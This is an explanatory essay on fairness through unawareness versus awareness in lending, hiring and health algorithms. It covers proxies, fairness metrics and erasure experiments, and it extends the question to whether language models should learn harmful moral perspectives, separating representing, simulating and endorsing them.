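# Fairness through awareness and through unawareness, and whether the argument extends to harmful moral perspectives

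## Protected attributes, moral perspectives and the two approaches

Research on machine-learning fairness studies how models discriminate when they make decisions about people, and how to prevent it. A basic question is whether a model should have access to race, sex and other characteristics on which it should not discriminate. Withholding these characteristics is called fairness through unawareness, and using them openly to measure and correct unfair results is called fairness through awareness. A similar question arises for language models, which pick up moral outlooks, including cruel ones, from the people whose writing they learn from.

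Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model receives an applicant's income, debts, payment history and postcode, and predicts whether she will repay. The bank must choose whether to include her race as well. The model cannot use race directly if the bank withholds it. Including race lets the bank compare how the model treats Black and white applicants and adjust the results, but it also puts race into a decision where race is not supposed to count.

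The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars US lenders from asking about an applicant's race. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. For certain loans secured on a home, it has to ask so that regulators can monitor the results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also barred lenders from considering race "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless another law allowed or required it. A mortgage lender can therefore hold a record of an applicant's race that it may not use to decide on her loan.

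Developers of a language model that reads and writes text for the same bank, or for a school or a newspaper, must decide whether it should learn how a racist or a torturer reasons. They could try to remove all such reasoning from the text it learns from, or leave it in and hope that the model will recognise it and correct for it. One argument, by analogy with lending, is that they should leave it in because a model cannot correct for what it cannot recognise.

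### Classifiers, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

The bank's model is a classifier, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define in *Fairness Through Awareness* as a mapping from individuals to outcomes. Their classifier is randomised, so each person gets a probability of each outcome, here approval or refusal, rather than a fixed answer. In practice, many lenders compute a score first and approve everyone above a threshold. Raising the threshold turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid.

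A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision is not supposed to discriminate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Protected Attributes and "Fairness through Unawareness"* adds that the law or an organisation's own values can determine which attributes are protected, and lists religion, national origin, marital status, age and socioeconomic status as common examples.

A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is the standard example, since in many cities people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. Where many features carry the same information (redundant encoding), deleting the explicit record of race does not remove that information. Proxies can also serve a benign purpose. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes methods that use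 them to infer people's missing group membership and estimate how fairly a system treats those people. If the proxy predicts the real attribute poorly, the estimate of bias can be too high or too low.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a bank marks down an applicant because she is Black. Disparate impact is using a rule that does not mention the attribute but disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the bank might refuse everyone from certain postcodes, and most of those applicants might be Black.

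Disparate impact is not automatically illegal. According to an informal staff letter from the EEOC (2000), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the worker must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial and significant adverse effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still try to prove that another available practice would serve the same purpose with less impact.

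Federal agencies have recently abandoned disparate-impact liability in lending. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a final rule of April 22, 2026 that removed the "effects test", the disparate-impact provision, from the credit regulations and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability. The rule also stops lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which address documented disparities. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives July 21 as the effective date. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). These changes push US lenders towards unawareness, because lenders face less legal risk from an unintended disparity and have fewer lawful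 ways to use race to shrink one. On October 29, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a suit against the rule on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

### Three ways to compare groups

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on which numbers one compares. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups applied to the bank, and the bank knew that 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The counts below are invented.

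| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |
| **All approved** | **50 of 100** | **32 of 100** |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group:

Pr(approved | group A) = Pr(approved | group B)

The bank fails this test because the two groups' rates are 50% and 32%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, mention a looser version, modelled on an "80% rule" in the legal literature, which is violated only when one group's rate is no more than 80% of the other's. The bank fails that too, since 32 is 64% of 50.

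Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in the same paper, compares like with like. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default:

Pr(approved | group A, would repay) = Pr(approved | group B, would repay)

Pr(approved | group A, would default) = Pr(approved | group B, would default)

The bank passes here because, in each group, it approves 80% of the people who would repay (40 of 50, and 16 of 20) and 20% of the people who would default (10 of 50, and 16 of 80). A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay.

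A score is calibrated within each group if, in both group A and group B, 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay, and likewise for every other score. The table has only two "scores", approve and refuse. In group A, 40 of the 50 people approved would repay, but in group B only 16 of the 32 approved would. Approval therefore means an 80% chance of repayment in group A and a 50% chance in group B, so the bank's decisions are not calibrated.

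Fixing one failure tends to cause another. To reach demographic parity by approving more of group B, the bank would have to lend to 18 more people there, of whom at most 4 would repay. Even a perfect predictor, which approved exactly the 50 and the 20 who would repay, would violate demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues count this against the criterion. They add that a lender could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also cite a concurrent result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised odds, the criterion Hardt and colleagues propose. Equalised odds also doesn't account for the causes of the outcomes it uses, so a lender could satisfy it even if people in group B default more often because lenders have long charged them more.

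### Unawareness and awareness

Under fairness through unawareness, the bank leaves the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. This approach assumes, as MIT OpenCourseWare puts it, that decisions will be fair if the people or systems making them are unaware of the attribute. The requirement applies to the inputs, so a model can meet it whatever its approval rates are.

"Fairness through awareness" has two senses. In the 2011 paper by Dwork and colleagues, it means treating similar people similarly, and the "awareness" is an explicit measure of how alike two people are for the task. In later usage, it also covers any method that uses the protected attribute to measure or correct unfairness, such as setting a different score threshold for each group. Wang and colleagues note that similarity-based fairness does not require explicit demographic information, so a bank could in principle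 be "aware" in the 2011 sense without recording anyone's race. The parallel with language models relies on the broader sense.

### Language models and what is inside them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing one and adding it to the text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any document, whether a recipe or a racist pamphlet. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use example answers and feedback to shape how the model behaves. An aligned model is one that has been post-trained to be helpful and to avoid harm.

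*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because their values stay the same. Knowing who is speaking makes the next sentence easier to predict, so several researchers have proposed that pretraining teaches models to simulate the speakers in their data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises one version of this idea, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining produces a repertoire of humans, fictional characters and other agents, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is a hypothesis, though there is some evidence for it.

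The evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The model has an internal representation of a concept when some pattern in those numbers tracks the concept. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether, for instance, the text expresses fear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) applied emotion probes to base models and to versions further trained to follow instructions. The probes did equally well on both, which suggests that pretraining had already created the representation. A probe on its own shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

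Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations that is linked to a concept. The researcher often finds the direction by averaging the activations over text that shows a trait and subtracting the average over text that does not. If the model uses the direction, adding it to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for character traits from successive snapshots of a base model and used each to steer both the finished base model and its post-trained versions. Directions from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained model. Post-training had weakened the traits, mostly at a stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but had not replaced the directions. According to *Story Imprinting*,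 other researchers have found such a direction for "evil".

### Representing, simulating and endorsing

A harmful moral perspective is an outlook, such as a racist's or a sadist's, that makes seriously harmful conduct seem permissible or required. It is a way of weighing reasons, including which people count, what they deserve, and which kinds of suffering matter. This makes it different from a dangerous fact, such as the recipe for a poison.

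A loan officer in the 1950s might believe that Black families lower the value of any street they move to, and that it is his duty to refuse them loans. A model can relate to an outlook like his in three ways.

- A model **represents** his perspective if it has an internal concept of it. Its activations differ in a consistent way when a text reasons as he does, and a probe could pick up the difference, even if the model never writes a word in his voice.
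- It **simulates** the perspective if it produces what he would say. A historian asks for the memo he might have written to his manager, and the model writes it.
- It **endorses** the perspective if the outlook guides its own conduct. The bank sets the model to work on real applications, and it marks down Black families for the officer's reasons, though nobody asked it to play him.

Endorsing, on this definition, depends on a model's conduct and not on whether it has beliefs, which is disputed. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs or goals to a dialogue agent, because the underlying model is a simulator and the characters it plays can only appear to have them. With a dialogue agent, the paper says, "it is role-play all the way down". On that view, even the helpful Assistant is a part. But the paper concedes that once role-play has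 real effects, through a user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". If the model turns down a family for the officer's reasons, the family loses the house whether or not the model is only playing a part.

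## Why removing a protected attribute often leaves discrimination in place

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define an algorithm as fair through unawareness so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes to reach its decision. Any rule based only on the other features a model can observe about a person qualifies. Kusner and colleagues find the definition's simplicity compelling, but warn that some of these features may carry discriminatory information much as the protected attributes do, in ways that are easy to overlook.

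### Redundant encoding

Dwork and colleagues had already made this objection in 2011, in an appendix called "Catalog of Evils", which lists discriminatory practices that a good definition of fairness should rule out. The first is blatant discrimination, in which a bank checks whether an applicant belongs to a protected group and treats her worse if she does. The second is discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which the bank replaces that check with one that is equivalent in practice. Dwork and colleagues call this a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", their name for unawareness.

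"Fairness Through Awareness" gives an example from Facebook, where users could state their sex and whether they were interested in men or women. Deleting both entries "almost surely does not hide homosexuality", because a man's friends have entries too. An informal study cited in the paper, nicknamed "Gaydar", found a threshold for predicting whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. After months or years of online activity, so many records reflect a person's group that deleting any one of them does little to hide it.

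The catalogue also includes redlining as a well-known form of redundant encoding. Redlining is the refusal of financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or not white. Dwork and colleagues add a more general version, in which the protected group makes up a larger share of the area the bank cuts off than of the whole population, but not necessarily a majority of that area.

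Dwork and colleagues say that redundant encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows they exist, so a bank can carry out this "attack" without intending to discriminate. Training a model to predict past decisions rewards it for using any feature that improves its predictions. If race influenced those decisions, features that reveal race will improve the predictions.

Checking features one at a time can miss proxies for a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), whose author works at the lending company Upstart, discusses a distinction between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal the group only in combination. For example, suppose two groups are the same size and three features each point to the right group 80% of the time, independently of one another. Choosing the group that at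 least two of the features point to is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

A reviewer who looks only at averages can miss a feature that reveals group membership on its own. Sharma describes a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. If only a few members have a "yes", the feature correlates only weakly with membership overall, yet every "yes" identifies a member with certainty. Sharma therefore proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value or range of values.

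According to Sharma, lenders tend to sort features into green, yellow and red lists and delete the ones they classify as proxies. This makes the model less accurate, because many proxies also help predict repayment. The length of someone's credit history, for example, could help predict repayment but also indicates their age. Lenders still use some features that differ between groups, such as credit scores, which the industry has accepted. Lenders also need some information about race to tell which features are proxies for it. They rarely record race, so they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses.

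### A hiring model that never sees the group

An example shows how much discrimination can survive. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a firm, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past recruiters hired 80% of the qualified applicants from A, 40% of the qualified applicants from B, and nobody else. Within each group, where people live is unrelated to whether they are qualified, but 90% of A live in the north of the city and 90% of B live in the south.

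The firm trains a model on these records to predict whether a recruiter would have hired someone. The model receives each applicant's qualification and postcode but not her group. For qualified applicants, its best prediction is the past hiring rate in their part of the city.

| Qualified applicants | From A | From B | Hired in the past | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45 | 5 | 36 + 2 = 38 | 38 / 50 = 0.76 |
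| South | 5 | 45 | 4 + 18 = 22 | 22 / 50 = 0.44 |

Since 90% of qualified A applicants live in the north, their average score is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.728. The average for B is 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.472. The model's gap is therefore 0.256, which is 64% of the recruiters' gap of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, even though the model has no record of anyone's group.

How much of the gap survives depends on how segregated the city is. If a share *p* of A lives in the north and the same share of B lives in the south, the model keeps (2*p* − 1)² of the gap. The term is squared because segregation both widens the difference between the two postcodes' scores and divides the groups more unevenly between the postcodes. The model keeps none of the gap at *p* = 0.5, 16% at 0.7, and 96% at 0.99.

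A cutoff can widen the gap. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it interviews every qualified northerner and no southerners, which means 90% of the qualified applicants from A and 10% of those from B. This gap is twice as large as the recruiters' own. The model also treats people differently from how the recruiters would have, because their neighbours' history helps the five qualified B applicants in the north and hurts the five qualified A applicants in the south.

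In this example, the firm can easily fix the problem by dropping the postcode too. Recruiters hired 60 of the 100 qualified applicants, so every qualified applicant now scores 0.60 and the gap closes. The firm loses no useful information, because the postcode had no bearing on who could do the job. Most real features are harder to drop. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, mention audits of hiring models in which applicants' schools and extracurricular activities served as proxies for gender, but those features may also be relevant to an applicant's skills.

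The problem in the example came from the records, because the firm trained its model to predict what recruiters did rather than who would do the job well. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in which a city uses arrest records to estimate crime in each neighbourhood. Where people live depends on their race because of historically segregated housing, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. In their scenario, people of different races are equally likely to break the law, but the arrest records make residents of heavily policed areas look more criminal, and deleting the race column would not change that.

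### When the same score means different things

Even a firm or university that found and deleted every proxy could still treat people unfairly. Suppose a university admits applicants who score at least 600 on a test. Everyone in group A has had coaching that added 50 points to their score, and nobody in group B has had any. An applicant from A who would have scored 570 without coaching gets 620 and is admitted, while an equally able applicant from B gets 570 and is rejected.

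The unfairness here comes from the way coaching distorts the test score, not from a proxy. The score is probably the most relevant fact the university has, and deleting it would remove the information about ability along with the distortion. Deleting the applicants' postcodes and schools would not help either, and could do harm, because a model might have used them to work out who had been coached. To interpret a score of 620, the university needs to know whether 50 of the points came from coaching, and in this example it can tell from the applicant's group. A direct record of coaching would be better, since in real life some people in A would have gone without coaching and some in B would have paid for it.

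Kusner and colleagues give a more formal example of the same failure. A car insurer wants to predict accidents but cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone satisfies the definition of unawareness but overcharges members of that race.

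Adding race to the model fixes the problem. In a simple linear version, the preference for red cars is the sum of two parts:

preference for red = aggression + (a fixed amount for members of that race)

An insurer that knows a driver's race can subtract the fixed amount and is left with aggression, which is what it wanted to measure. Kusner and colleagues prove that in a linear model, ordinary regression on colour and race together is equivalent to regression on aggression. They conclude that leaving race out "may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world".

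This result depends on a causal assumption the insurer has to make. If race were connected to accidents in some other way, for instance because some neighbourhoods had more dangerous roads, the same regression would also capture that connection, and the insurer would charge people for it.

### Erasing the group from inside the model

A model first turns its inputs into an internal representation, then makes its prediction from that representation. A developer who worries about proxies might train the model so that the representation has the same distribution in every group, which should make it impossible to recover anyone's group from it. This is more thorough than deleting inputs, but unlike unawareness, it requires the developer to know people's groups during training.

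Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, examined this approach both mathematically and in experiments. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, and the model therefore satisfies demographic parity. When the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, equal approval rates force the model to make mistakes. Parikh and colleagues use a known bound:

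e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Here e₀ and e₁ are the shares of wrong decisions in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of people with the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. To see why the bound holds, suppose the model approves the same share *r* of each group. If a share π of a group would repay, at least a share |*r* − π| of that group's decisions must be wrong, because the model has approved too many people or too few. For any *r*, these minimum error shares for the two groups add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|.

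In the loan example from the previous section, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, so if the bank approves both groups at the same rate, the two error rates must add up to at least 30%. If it approves 35 of every 100 people in each group, it makes at least 15 mistakes per 100 in both. If it approves 50 of every 100, it can avoid mistakes in group A but makes at least 30 per 100 in group B. As Parikh and colleagues note, all of the errors may fall on one group.

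They tested this on five tabular datasets and two tasks of diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. On the tabular datasets, they varied how much outcomes differed between groups. In the condition reported here, they widened the difference by removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. They compared standard training with two kinds of erasure. Full erasure is meant to produce the same distribution of representations in each group. Erasure within outcomes is meant to do this only among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay, so the groups can still differ overall.

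To check whether the erasure worked, they also trained probes to recover each person's group from the representation. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Adult, a standard US census dataset for predicting income, and for a Dutch census dataset. The equalised-odds gap measures how much the groups differ in the rates that equalised odds requires to be equal.

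| | Standard training | Full erasure | Erasure within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult:** accuracy (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| **Adult:** demographic-parity gap | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| **Adult:** equalised-odds gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| **Dutch:** accuracy (AUROC) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| **Dutch:** demographic-parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| **Dutch:** equalised-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

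Full erasure nearly eliminated the demographic-parity gap on both datasets, as the mathematics predicts, so someone who cares only about equal approval rates could call it a success. But it also made the model less accurate and widened the equalised-odds gap, from 0.05 to 0.31 on the Dutch data. This means that among people with the same true outcome, the model's treatment depended more on their group than it had before erasure.

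Full erasure widened the equalised-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, from 0.15 to 0.11. On both X-ray tasks, erasure roughly halved the gap and lowered AUROC by only 0.01. Erasure was less complete there, since probes could still recover the patient's group with an AUROC of about 0.63, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier successes with erasure also occurred because the methods only reduced the group information instead of removing it.

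Erasure within outcomes did better, lowering the equalised-odds gap on every dataset except a crime dataset with very little data for one group, and reducing AUROC by at most 0.03. Parikh and colleagues conclude that standard training encodes more information about people's groups than necessary, and that developers should reduce this excess without trying to remove all group information. Even this milder form of erasure can hide important information, because if one group's patients tend to be more seriously ill, the method has to give patients with different severities the same representation.

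A bank or hospital that successfully erases group information from its model could also lose the benefit when its applicants or patients change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data where both groups had the same rate of positive outcomes, then tested them on populations where the rates differed. With full erasure, the demographic-parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

These experiments used artificially altered data and covered only classification, but they show that being able to recover a person's group from a model is poor evidence that the model is unfair. For example, if a disease is more common in women, a probe could recover patients' sex from a model that encodes only the disease's symptoms.

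### Ban the box

Hiding information can also change how people discriminate. Many US job applications used to include a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have one. These laws hide the criminal record, but employers can often still tell an applicant's race, for instance from their name. In machine learning, the developer usually does the reverse, hiding race and leaving its correlates in place.

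Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Employers that asked were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record, so the question had been a serious obstacle for applicants with one. Among employers that had asked, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43% more afterward. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers used race to guess who had a record, and overestimated how much felony conviction rates differ between Black and white people.

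Evidence on actual employment is much weaker. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. An earlier version estimated that the laws reduced the probability of employment by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, later found that some of the laws in this analysis had been miscoded. After they corrected the errors, the estimates from one national survey stayed about the same, but those from a second, much larger survey were no longer statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the finding is not robust.

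Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, studied a longer period, 2004 to 2019, and found no systematic effect on the employment of men without a college degree. They did find that employment fell by three to four points among young Black men before 2014, close to Doleac and Hansen's figure. The drop came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang doubt that such narrow laws could have had so large an effect.

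The two sets of results may be compatible. Agan and Starr measured callbacks from employers that had removed the box, whereas the employment studies covered everyone in places with a law, including men who applied to firms that ignored it. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey of the Minneapolis–St Paul area in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, despite the ban. The experiment is good evidence that employers can guess from race when they lack a fact about an applicant. It is still uncertain whether this kept many Black men from getting jobs.

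### The case for leaving the attribute out

Most fairness researchers consider it settled that unawareness is inadequate. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026), for example, calls it "well documented as insufficient". But it can still be better than including the protected attribute, as the hiring example shows. If the firm had included group membership as an ordinary input, the model would have learned the recruiters' preferences exactly and scored qualified applicants from A at 0.80 and those from B at 0.40. That model would have kept the whole gap, while the blind model kept 64% of it.

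*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) reports the same pattern in real data. Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate on a task while treating individuals and groups differently. If one of these models doesn't use the protected attribute and has a smaller gap between groups, a developer can choose it with almost no loss of accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver trained models with and without a protected attribute on two US census datasets and a Swiss dataset of job seekers. Leaving the attribute out never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and it reduced the gap in positive predictions by between 15% and 80%.

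Part of the explanation is how logistic regression, a very common method, uses a group label. It adds up an applicant's weighted features and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at 50%. Belonging to a group shifts the total by the same amount for every member. In one of Höltgen and Oliver's examples, a shift that moves one person from 90% to 95% moves another from 50% to 68%. Since the cutoff is usually 50%, a modest average difference between groups can decide the outcome for many people near it.

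In one example, a model used only education and sex to predict whether people in New York census data earned at least $50,000. It predicted a high income for women only if they had at least a master's degree, but for men an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, was enough. It predicted a high income for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. Without sex as an input, it did so for 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, and accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

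A proposed Austrian system for allocating job training would sort unemployed people by their risk of staying unemployed and offer expensive training only to those at medium risk. It subtracted points for being a woman, and it would have put 5% of women but only 3% of men in the high-risk group, which was not offered this training. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system with the Swiss data. With sex as an input, their more flexible model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the high-risk group. Without sex as an input, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUROC was nearly the same (0.697 instead of 0.700).

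These results are a good reason not to add a protected attribute to a model as just another predictor. They are much less informative about using the attribute to correct a model, because Höltgen and Oliver did not compare blind models with deliberate corrections such as separate cutoffs for each group. Höltgen and Oliver also state that unawareness is not enough to ensure fairness, and they could tell that the blind models were fairer only because their data recorded everyone's sex, race or citizenship.

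*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) makes that comparison using simulated loan applicants. Every model lost money under the default assumptions about interest and losses, but the blind model lost the least, at $154,000, compared with $180,000 for a model that used every attribute and between $365,000 and $450,000 for models with cutoffs adjusted by group. The blind model also narrowly satisfied the 80% rule for men and women, with the lower approval rate at 80.5% of the higher one.

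The blind model did badly on race, however. The disadvantaged group's approval rate was only 25.6% of the other group's, which was better than the 7.8% for the model that used every attribute but still far below 80%. Adjusting the cutoffs by race made the two rates almost equal, at the highest cost of all the models. Bansal nevertheless ranks the blind model first overall, on a score that combines profit and fairness. The data were synthetic, and Bansal warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies, which would make blindness less effective.

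The evidence suggests that blindness works under two conditions. The remaining features must reveal little about the group, even in combination, so that a model trained on biased decisions cannot reproduce the bias. They must also mean the same thing in each group, unlike the scores of coached and uncoached applicants. The firm in the hiring example meets both conditions once it drops the postcode. When the first condition holds only partly, a blind model may still be fairer than one that treats the group as an ordinary predictor, but it can also be less fair than the recruiters it learned from if it applies a cutoff to the scores. A firm needs to know the group membership of at least some of its applicants to find out which of these situations it is in.

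## What using a protected attribute makes possible

The "awareness" in Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) is the measure of similarity between people described earlier, but some researchers have read the title as advice to tell a model people's race or sex. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, describe the 2011 paper as incorporating protected attributes directly into the model.

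### Treating similar people similarly

The measure, written d(x, y), assigns a distance to every pair of people. In the simplest version, 0 means that two people are the same for the purpose of the decision, and 1 means that they are completely different. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the distance between the two people's outcome probabilities. Mathematicians call this constraint a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.8, it must approve the other with probability between 0.7 and 0.9.

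Many classifiers meet this condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. The bank can choose whichever suits it best. Dwork and colleagues represent its interests by a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the bank of giving outcome a to person x, and the bank solves this problem:

minimise the average loss L(x, a), subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair

Suppose the bank expects to earn $300 by lending to Ann and to lose $200 by lending to Beth, and the two are 0.1 apart. It would approve Ann and refuse Beth without the condition, but with it, the bank's best option is to always approve Ann and to approve Beth with probability 0.9, for an expected profit of $120. If it expected to lose $400 on Beth, its best option would be to refuse Beth and approve Ann with probability 0.1, for an expected profit of $30. The bank has to treat them both well or both badly, so the outcome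 depends heavily on who sets the distances.

The condition also limits the gap between the groups' approval rates. If every applicant from group B has a counterpart in group A at a distance of at most 0.1, the two rates can differ by at most 0.1. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that the largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance achievable by matching applicants across the two groups. If the groups are far apart under the measure, the condition permits a large gap.

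A good measure of how similar people are may depend on their groups. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a minority steers its most talented students towards science and engineering, while everyone else steers theirs towards finance. An employer that looks for talent among economics students will pick the wrong people from the minority, even if it hires the same share of each group. A better measure would treat the minority's best engineering students as similar to the majority's best finance students, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

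Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, read the idea behind *Fairness Through Awareness* more broadly, as recognising sensitive information in order to correct for it. This is the later sense of "awareness", and it can conflict with the Lipschitz condition. Their version of the condition requires that two people with the same qualifications get the same result whatever their groups. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate way to equalise the groups' results breaks this rule unless the results were already equal.

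Dwork and colleagues anticipated the conflict and proposed "fair affirmative action," which requires equal results for the two groups and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between groups. A university might then treat the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group like the strongest applicants from the other group, even if their test scores differ.

### Where the attribute comes in

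Awareness, in the later sense, allows a protected attribute to be used at several points. An auditor can use it to compare a model's results across groups, which requires only a sample of people whose groups are known. A developer can use it during training to correct the records or penalise unequal results. A firm can also use it when making decisions, either as an input to the model or to set a different cutoff for each group, which requires knowing every new applicant's group.

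The choice matters a great deal in the hiring example from the previous section. The model that was given each applicant's group copied the recruiters' preferences exactly, which made it worse for group B than the blind model.

Suppose an audit convinces the firm that the recruiters discriminated. According to its records, the recruiters had hired 20 of the 50 qualified applicants from B. The firm relabels another 20, spread evenly across the postcodes, as people the recruiters should have hired, so that B's rate is also 80%. It then retrains the model.

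| Model | Qualified, from A | Qualified, from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, original records | 0.728 | 0.472 | 0.256 |
| Aware, original records | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Aware, corrected records | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Blind, corrected records | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

With the corrected records, including group as an input to the model makes no difference. The firm needed group information only to correct the records. It could also have kept the original records and the aware model and set a lower cutoff for B. If it interviewed applicants from A who scored above 0.5 and those from B who scored above 0.25, it would interview every qualified applicant.

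Both remedies combine awareness with a requirement that qualified applicants from the two groups have the same chance. Awareness without this requirement made things worse. The requirement also rests on the judgment that qualified applicants from A and B are equally good, which could not be established from the records. If that judgment were false, the correction would introduce an error.

### Auditing a race-blind health algorithm

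The best-known audit of this kind examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that it covered about 100 million people. The algorithm did not use race explicitly, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) points out. It scored patients by expected healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

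Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) used patients' self-reported race to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had been getting less care for the same illnesses, partly because poorer patients find it harder to reach a doctor, and the algorithm treated their lower costs as a sign of better health. Healthcare Dive reported that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients directed to the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

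An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The fault was in choosing to predict costs, and an auditor could find it only by comparing the scores with another measure of health, separately for each race.

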